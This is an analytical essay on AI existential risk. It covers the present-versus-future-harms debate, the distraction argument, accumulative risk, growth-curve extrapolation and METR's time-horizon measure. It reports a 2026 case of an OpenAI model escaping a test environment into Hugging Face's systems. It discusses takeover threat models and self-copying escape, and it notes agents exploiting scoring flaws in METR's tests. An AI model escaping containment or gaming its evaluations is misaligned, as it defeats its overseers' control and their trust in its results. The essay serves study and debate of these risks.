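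An existential catastrophe, though, may not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but an AI company can deploy a model in its own offices, where the model may have access to code and large numbers of chips. Christiano and Kokotajlo think this is where people could lose control. Slow adoption elsewhere protects well against accidents in places like hospitals, but it would do much less to prevent a takeover that begins inside an AI company.

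The distinction between capability and power is also less reassuring when a model can break into computers. If it can find thousands of unknown security flaws, it might be able to get access that nobody meant to give it. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said developers should assume that every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. He and Kapoor want society to become more resilient instead, partly by giving defenders AI tools that find and fix flaws before attackers can use them.

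But defenders have to adopt those tools, and organisations may do this as slowly as they adopt other technology. If so, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to limit AI's effects would also slow the defences, and the speed of AI progress would matter more to safety than they suggest.

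## The case for putting present harms first

Many sceptics also think that, even if an AI catastrophe is possible, talk of extinction gets in the way of dealing with the harm AI is already doing.

This became a public argument in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His case was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they were under, not fake. He said that researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they thought a competitor would otherwise get ahead.

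Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and added, as Fortune (2026) reported, that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to the Chinese news site TMTPost, he is worried about superintelligence that comes out of recursive self-improvement. He considers the models people use today low-risk.

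Hubinger didn't explain the figure in the post. It could come from assuming that superintelligence is nearly certain and would carry a risk just above 10%, or that it is less likely but would carry a higher risk.

### The replies to Coxon and Hubinger

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) believes Coxon about what people inside the companies think, but doubts that knowing how to build AI makes someone an expert on how the world works or how a war between humans and machines would go. He argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone do that well. This is a fair challenge to Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk. It is a weaker objection to claims about existential risk in general, since people could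 permanently lose control of their future without dying out.

Marcus also blames the warnings for making the leading companies richer and more powerful. For a decade, he says, investors have given these companies billions more whenever people warned that AI will kill everyone.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at his number. He wants urgent laws to deal with fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published three weeks later, he argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a public that assumes the people making the technology must know best.

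The journalist Branko Marcetic argues that the debate about superintelligence is largely beside the point because AI is already dangerous. His Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) describes an American military analyst who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot produced the false claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials looked into the report and called the operation off. The danger came from people trusting an unreliable chatbot and did not depend on the chatbot being highly intelligent.

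### What separates the two kinds of harm

Timing explains little of the disagreement between the two camps, even though people usually describe it as one about "present" and "future" harms. Hubinger is talking about the next ten years, and Kokotajlo about the next two or three. If timing were the main issue, the camps should have moved closer together as forecasts got shorter, but as of September 2026 they hadn't.

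The quality of the evidence matters more, because evidence about extinction can only be indirect. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They argue that experts' probabilities for unprecedented events are personal judgements, and that putting them into formulas makes them look more precise than they are. They object especially to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because no present harm can then outweigh the result.

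*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) compared that reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else in life. The comparison works against anyone who wants to put extinction first despite thinking it very unlikely, but not against Hubinger, whose estimate is 10%. A 10% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. If his estimate is even roughly right, extinction is a top priority by ordinary standards, so the dispute is about whether the estimate deserves any trust. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who leaves extinction out of their plans is in effect treating it as very unlikely.

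A third difference is that extinction would affect everybody, whereas present harms often fall on people with little power over the technology. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that both sides of the usual debate give too little attention to the global South, and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models. The paper doesn't dismiss existential risk, but it questions why wealthy people in the global North should decide that it matters most. This is a reason to ask who is setting the priorities, though it doesn't show that the risk is small.

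Critics also want to make clear who is responsible. In one 2026 incident, an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and many reports said it had "gone rogue". Ball prefers computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account, which points out that the usual safeguards were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On this account, OpenAI had failed to secure its own test. But people who fear extinction blame companies too. Coxon's first complaint was that neither of his former employers was "acting responsibly".

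Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously and reject only the idea that superintelligence should be the sole focus. They particularly object to the assumption that it is inevitable, because this turns a choice about which systems to build into a question of how to cope with them. AlgorithmWatch's work includes tools for assessing how AI affects people's rights and investigations into the conditions of the workers who train it. Before regional elections in Germany and national ones in Switzerland, it also found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably cover regional candidates.

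### The distraction argument

The claim that talk of extinction crowds out other problems is often just asserted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* turns it into an argument with premises:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
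2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase, and it probably also explains much of the growing worry about extinction. Marcus's claim about investors has the same problem, since investment and warnings could both be responses to better AI.

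Technology executives have a lot of influence on policy. So did executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who usually played risks down, which suggests that the influence comes from money and power rather than from frightening people. Companies also still react to present scandals. In 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. The same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on problems such as deepfakes.

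The second premise assumes that the supply of attention is fixed, so paying more to one danger leaves less for another. *Examining Popular Arguments* replies that worry about extinction may also draw attention to AI's other risks, but grants that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about an AI takeover.

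The paper finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but the paper's case against the argument is not very strong either. It relies on a few examples, and one of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. Newsom's deepfake laws show that politicians had not forgotten present harms, but we can't tell from them how many more such laws California would have passed if nobody had been talking about catastrophe.

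Richards and colleagues give a better account of how distraction could happen, one that doesn't assume executives are cynical. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. Rules designed for superintelligence may also suit present problems badly. Stopping companies from releasing their models openly might help keep an AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop, but they think the risk should not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, partly because they expect people to have several chances to intervene before a superintelligence could become dangerous.

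Limited resources force trade-offs, but the trade-off may not be between reducing existential risk and addressing AI's present harms. A donor who stopped funding work on the risks of superintelligence might switch to malaria prevention, which would not help people harmed by biased algorithms.

### Testing distraction on readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

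One group in each experiment read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how big their impact would be.

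The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right about ordinary readers, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

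| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons, only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction argument. The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed significance and did not appear again in the larger third study. In that study, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

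This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about what months of heavy coverage would do. The experiments also let people rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature with limited time or a foundation with limited money has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but their main results cover only the ratings, and none of their measures could show what happens to budgets or laws. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

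Campaigners who fear extinction may struggle to keep the public engaged by warning about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about existential risk had not produced lasting public engagement, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. Hubinger's later post had more than 37 million views, but that doesn't show that it produced lasting engagement.

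### Laws and grants

The best evidence about laws and money is older, from 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk and the subject first got wide attention. President Biden's executive order on AI that October, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk. But *Examining Popular Arguments* argues that international summits naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on local air pollution.

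Organisations that work on present harms kept their funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how long.

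Funding for work on superintelligence was also large. According to Loi and colleagues, Open Philanthropy alone had directed $336 million to AI safety research. But none of these figures show that the money or the legislators' time would otherwise have gone to present harms, which the distraction argument requires. They do rule out, at least for 2023, the strongest version of that argument, in which concern about extinction quickly deprives everything else of money and attention.

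### When ordinary harms add up

Some researchers think it is a mistake to contrast present harms with existential risk, because those harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. In the more familiar decisive kind, a superintelligence suddenly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover from shocks, until one more shock causes a permanent collapse.

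Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, governments watch their citizens constantly, and badly secured household devices give hackers a way into important networks. Each problem looks survivable alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Governments need the public's co-operation to restore order, but after years of manipulation people no longer trust them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

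The harms interact, so their combined effect can be much larger than their sum. A blackout is easier to survive where people believe official instructions, and disinformation does less damage when the power is working. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to co-operate, and the world then can't deal with existential threats. Marcetic's story of the Chinese ship shows what one link in such a chain might look like, since a war between the United States and China could become nuclear. It also shows resilience working, because somebody checked the report in time.

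One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be. Connections between countries might even help recovery, if less damaged places could assist the rest. The scenario therefore shows that accumulative risk is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive kind, but gives no probability for either, and leaves it to future research to find the thresholds at which accumulated harm becomes dangerous.

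If the accumulative view is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk. But the view doesn't cover all present harms, as Kasirzadeh acknowledges. An AI company that copies an illustrator's work without paying may be doing something wrong, but it is hard to see how this would help end civilisation. It also seems odd to defend a wrongly arrested person mainly because wrongful arrests could contribute to extinction, when the arrest itself is reason enough.

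Kasirzadeh's practical proposal is easier to accept than the theory. It suggests a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share warnings, as financial regulators do, together with central oversight of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Some measures would satisfy both camps. Richards and colleagues think everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, and better security at AI companies would answer both Mitchell's criticism of OpenAI and Christiano's fear that someone will steal a dangerous system. Open release is harder to agree on, because a rule that helps with one camp's concern may make the other's worse.

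### When a distant hazard becomes a present one

Fast progress can turn a future danger into a present one. In 2023, Richards and colleagues could treat AI that acts beyond human control as a hypothetical problem for future regulators. By September 2026, Ball and Mitchell were discussing a model that had got out of its test environment, and they complained about the company's poor security. The hazard had become a present one, at least in a mild form.

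Short doubling times make such changes easy to miss. Suppose some kind of fraud becomes practical once AI's time horizon is 16 times what it is now. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is only 16 months away. A government that waits for the first victims before drafting a law could easily be too late.

AI progress doesn't affect every harm in the same way, though. Better models may make fewer of the mistakes that Marcetic worries about, such as inventing a ship's cargo, while becoming more useful to fraudsters. People could also check AI's work less as it becomes more reliable, so that the remaining mistakes do more damage.

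A hazard also doesn't deserve priority just because it is already present. Suppose a charity can either prevent 100 deaths that AI would otherwise cause, or pay for research that cuts the risk of extinction by one part in 100,000 of its current level. With 8 billion people alive, the research saves 8,000 lives on average if the risk is 10%, but only eight if the risk is 0.01%. The speed of AI progress may affect someone's estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show whether the research would reduce it. A nearer danger may also be more urgent, but urgency is separate from how bad the danger is and how much anyone can do about it.

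Loi and colleagues would object to doing the sum at all, because they don't accept that benefits elsewhere can simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. On that view, a person jailed because of a faulty face-recognition match has a claim to be released and compensated, whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty.

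## What extending a growth curve can and cannot establish

People who say superintelligence is two years away, or fifty, usually assume that something that has grown steadily will keep growing. They used Moore's Law this way to predict when human-level AI would arrive, long before anyone could measure what AI systems could do. Moore's Law is probably the most successful forecast of its kind, but people have often drawn conclusions from it that it could not support.

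### What Moore saw doubling

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) examined how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the chip's cost over more of them, but past a certain number, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. The number with the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and was doubling every year. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years and the number to reach 65,000 by 1975, though he called the rate beyond the short term "a bit more uncertain".

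Moore based this prediction on only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The prediction was still close. The lithography expert Chris Mack writes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that by 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components. That was one doubling short of the ten Moore had predicted.

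That year Moore also slowed his forecast to one doubling every two years. He had worked out that progress came from smaller components, bigger chips and "cleverness" in using up the empty space between components, and the new memory chips had almost no empty space left. Intel soon gave up on those chips, but the number of components on microprocessors did go on to double about every two years. The line on Moore's chart was still straight, so he couldn't have predicted the slowdown without knowing what was causing the growth.

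The Moore's Law curve stayed smooth because chipmakers put more and more effort into it, not because it is a law of nature. They came to treat it as a target, and a company that missed it risked falling behind its competitors. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

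For decades, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and let it use less power, so people began to use "Moore's Law" to mean that computers get faster. Then clock speeds stalled while transistors kept shrinking. The power a chip uses is proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage, and engineers had raised the speed by lowering the voltage. By the early 2000s, transistors were so small that current leaked through them even when they were off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, and running the chip faster would have overheated it.

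The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that the performance of a single processor grew about 100-fold per decade, doubling every 18 months, until around 2004, and about twofold per decade afterwards. By 2010 single processors were roughly ten times slower than the old trend implied, while the number of transistors per chip was still rising exponentially. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, which helps with work that can run in parallel, such as training AI models. But in 2003 both single-processor performance and transistor counts had been growing exponentially for decades, and nobody could have told from the shapes of the two curves which one was about to slow.

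### From chips to minds

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion operations per second. He extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that a supercomputer would have that much power by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil applied a similar method to trends from several technologies and forecast human-level AI for 2029. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 1998 essay that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, partly because the hardware would be ready by then.

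Estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, but a large error would change the forecast by only a few years. If Moravec's figure was ten times too low, computers would need another 3.3 doublings, which would take about five years at 18 months each. The bigger problem is that a computer as powerful as a brain isn't intelligent without the right software. All three writers had reasons to think the software would follow, such as progress in understanding how the brain works, but those reasons didn't come from Moore's Law.

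Thorstad (2024) makes this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He rejects the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion will take AI orders of magnitude beyond humans. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI could approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth rates the hypothesis assumes.

Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad thinks that many people will find this implausible, and that anyone who believes it should explain what it means. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

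### Bostrom's 18 months

Thorstad applies this to a model in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the model, an AI system improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that the system doubles in capacity every 18 months while the effort stays roughly constant. He says this doubling rate would roughly match Moore's Law combined with advances in software.

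These assumptions have a surprising consequence. Doubling from 1 to 2 is a gain of one unit and doubling from 2 to 4 is a gain of two, so the same effort is producing bigger and bigger gains. The system must be getting easier to improve as it becomes more capable. Now suppose it also starts working on its own improvement, with an effort proportional to its intelligence. If we count from the moment when it contributes as much as its human developers, and call its intelligence at that moment 1, its growth follows

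**dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I)**

where I is intelligence and k is the growth rate that gives a doubling every 18 months when the humans work alone. The 1 in the brackets is the humans' effort and the I beside it is the system's own. Intelligence now doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nobody expects an infinite intelligence, but the model does show how an ordinary-looking doubling time can turn into an explosion.

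Thorstad rejects both of Bostrom's suppositions. Hardware was doubling, not intelligence, and Bloom and colleagues' figures show that effort was far from constant. He concludes that improvement has been getting harder. If so, Bostrom's model wouldn't predict even exponential growth.

I think he is right that Moore's Law can't support the model.

But Bostrom's doubling was a supposition, and it included advances in software, which the figures on chip research don't cover. Software could have become easier or harder to improve over the same period.

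The best reply to Thorstad's wider argument comes from evidence published after his paper. He invited his opponents to supply a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said nobody had produced a plausible one. METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially for years, is a reasonable candidate. Its growth makes it hard to maintain that exponential inputs only ever produce linear results. It doesn't show that Bostrom's model is right, though, because a system that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, or twice as good at designing AI.

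### Exponential growth without an explosion

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that exponential growth doesn't by itself imply an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double and won't make anyone unimaginably rich.

Even very fast exponential growth can have gradual effects. Felten estimates that computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold, and thinks this mattered a great deal but didn't fundamentally change human existence. People want computing power for its uses, such as finding new drugs, and each doubling seems to help less than the one before.

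Felten's main example is chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the points between them. The best programs gained about 50 rating points a year for more than 30 years, in almost a straight line, although computing power and algorithms were both improving exponentially. If designing better machines is like this, a machine that designs its successor will produce only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten finds this plausible but doesn't claim to know it. He thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain why machine design would be different.

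Some of Felten's readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential improvement. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he accepts the mathematics. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings, but an equivalent system could use their ratio, and on that scale the same programs would improve exponentially. A steady yearly gain in Elo multiplies a program's odds against its original version by the same factor each year. At 50 Elo points a year, a program gains 400 in eight years, which is enough to win about ten game points for every one won by its predecessor from eight years earlier.

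Felten still prefers Elo because chess officials chose it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. Those are fair reasons to use Elo for chess, but they don't help much with general intelligence, which has no agreed scale. So Thorstad's contrast between exponential inputs and linear results depends partly on the choice of scale, as does any claim that AI's abilities are growing exponentially.

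Whichever scale is used, though, the best programs now beat every human. They overtook the world champion by improving steadily, without an explosion. Felten and Thorstad may therefore be right about explosions, but that would not make AI safe, because steady growth can also carry a system past a dangerous level. It would take longer, which would give people more time to respond.

### Fitting the line and measuring the error

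The usual way to extend an exponential trend is to take logarithms. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months

**log₂ N = log₂ N₀ + t/d**

If a quantity N grows exponentially, a chart of log₂ N against time is a straight line that rises by one with each doubling. A forecaster fits a line to past data, calculates the doubling time from its slope, and extends the line to the level of interest.

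Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well extending past trends predicts the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. They picked a past year, estimated the trend from the previous six years of data, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with what happened. They did this more than 6,000 times.

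In their simplest model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks don't cancel out. If a factory fire raises costs this year, next year's progress starts from the higher level. The expected squared error is then roughly proportional to

**K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

where K is the size of a typical shock, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The τ by itself is there because shocks accumulate. The τ²/m is there because the forecaster has to estimate the slope, and a small mistake in the slope becomes a large one further out. The two are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, the uncertain slope is the larger source of error.

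Transistors show how large these errors can be. Their cost fell by about 40% a year, so a ten-year forecast would predict that it falls about 148-fold. If the forecast is based on only five yearly changes, the formula gives a typical error of 3.7-fold in either direction, so anything from a 40-fold to a 550-fold fall would be unsurprising. The cost might therefore reach a given level two and a half years early or late. With the full 37 yearly changes, the typical error shrinks to about 2.4-fold, or a little under two years.

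Real forecasts did somewhat worse than this, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, their model predicted the size of the errors well. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but at longer range progress tended to be a little slower than forecast. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so a steep trend isn't necessarily dependable.

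These results suggest that trends sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting becomes useless. However, Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past wouldn't have known to leave those out, so the method may look better than it would have been in practice. They also forecast costs, which have a natural unit, while measures of AI ability have none and most have only a few years of data.

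### When the line bends

Many things that grow exponentially at first later level off, tracing an S-shaped curve. In the standard version, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is only 1% lower than a true exponential's, and at half the ceiling it is 50% lower.

Suppose one quantity grows exponentially from 1, while another starts the same way but follows an S-curve that levels off at 1,000. After the exponential has doubled five times, the two quantities are 32 and 31. After ten doublings they are 1,024 and 506, and after 13 they are 8,192 and 891. The S-curve is already halfway to its ceiling before the two differ by a factor of two. A gap of that size could easily go unnoticed in a single measurement as imprecise as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

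Thorstad uses the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model implied that, if growth continued in the same way, the population would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

People can sometimes work out where the ceiling is, as Felten does for chess. Against a perfect opponent, a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves gets through about half of all 50-move games without one and breaks even in those games. The player therefore scores at least a quarter of the points, so perfect play is at most about 200 Elo points higher. A similar argument from the best programs' error rates puts perfect play at a rating of around 3,600. The best programs were already at 3,400 to 3,500, so Felten expected their progress to flatten within a few years. He based this forecast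 on knowledge of chess rather than on a bend in the curve. Nobody can do the same calculation for intelligence in general, so sceptics can't say where AI's growth must stop and their opponents can't show that the ceiling is far away.

A trend also depends on whatever is driving it. An older rule, Wright's law, makes this explicit by linking a technology's cost to experience instead of time. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of making one falls by a constant percentage. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared this rule with a simple time trend for 51 products and technologies and found that the two usually forecast about equally well. Total production tends to grow exponentially, and while it does, a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year.

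The two rules lead to different forecasts when yearly production stops growing. Suppose total production has been doubling every two years, and yearly output then stays constant. The next three doublings take about three, six and twelve years. A forecaster using the time trend would predict that costs will keep falling at the old rate, while one using Wright's law would predict a sharp slowdown. Past data can't easily show which is right, because both rules fitted it equally well. Lafond and colleagues also warn that falling costs may drive production rather than the other way round, since people buy more when prices are lower.

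Progress in AI also depends on things that have been growing, including computing power, money and research. If companies could no longer increase their spending, better algorithms would have to make up the difference or the trend would slow. Thorstad gives reasons to expect research to become less productive. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. A bottleneck in one part of a process can also limit the gains from speeding up the rest. If nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole job would be only ten times faster.

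These are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but they don't show when. Moore's Law lasted for decades even as research productivity fell, because companies hired more researchers. AI could now supply some of that extra labour itself, which might keep the trend going or make it steeper.

### An illustration: from two working days to a working year

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and we want to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, or a working year. That requires a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. The long-run pace is close to seven months per doubling, and the more recent pace is close to 3.6 months.

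| Time per doubling | Months from 16 to 2,000 hours | Extra months to 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 | 23 |
| 3.6 months | 25 | 12 |
| 3.6 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 19 | 5 |

The estimated date depends most on the assumed pace. It is about four years away on the long-run trend and about two on the recent one. Errors in the starting point matter much less. If the true horizon is eight hours instead of 16, the date is later by one doubling, which takes seven months at the slow pace and 3.6 months at the fast one.

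If doubling times keep shrinking as in the last row, any number of doublings would take no more than 36 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite within three years, much as intelligence does in Bostrom's model. The assumption looks modest over the first few doublings because each takes only slightly less time than the last. It can't hold all the way to an infinite horizon, but the calculation doesn't show where it would fail.

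The last column shows the effect of a dangerous level ten times higher. A tenfold increase always takes 3.3 doublings, so faster growth makes the delay shorter. When growth is fast, someone who thinks AI has to be far more capable before it becomes dangerous can predict a date only a year later than someone who doesn't.

But the table includes 2,000 hours only because that is how long people work in a year. Nothing in the growth of the horizon suggests that a system becomes dangerous at 200, 2,000 or 20,000 hours. An exponential curve has no special point at which it takes off. On an ordinary chart it seems to bend sharply upward, but the bend moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes, and it disappears on a logarithmic chart.

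Extending a growth curve can help predict when AI will reach a given level of capability, but it can't establish what level would let an AI system take control from humanity. A cook can predict when a steadily warming pan of water will reach 100 degrees, but knows that water boils at that temperature only because people have boiled it before. Chess programs had a similar reference point, since people could play against them and see who won. Nobody has watched an AI system become capable enough to take control from humanity, so any estimate of the level required has to come from studying what such a system would need to do and what could stop it. That level may also change. Better computer security could raise the capability an AI needs to do serious damage, while giving AI systems access to more of a company's computers could lower it.

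## What the capability measures track and what they miss

Growth in a measure can help predict dangerous abilities only if the measure is related to them. METR's time horizon is the measure people cite most. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang calling it "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. People often share METR's chart of it to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. METR doesn't claim this, and the way it calculates the horizon explains why.

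### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR picks tasks that have clear instructions and that a computer can mark, then times people doing them. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

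Next, an AI agent (a model with software that lets it use tools over many steps) tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct those scores.

Agents usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth curve to the results, which can be written as

**P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)**

where P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and s is how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, P is one half. To get P up to 80%, (t/h)^s has to fall to a quarter. If s is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours. If s is 0.6, its 80% horizon is only about an hour and a half.

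A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR hires also don't know the project they are working on, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. An agent's code might pass every test and still not be good enough for any colleague to accept.

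### From seven months to 3.6

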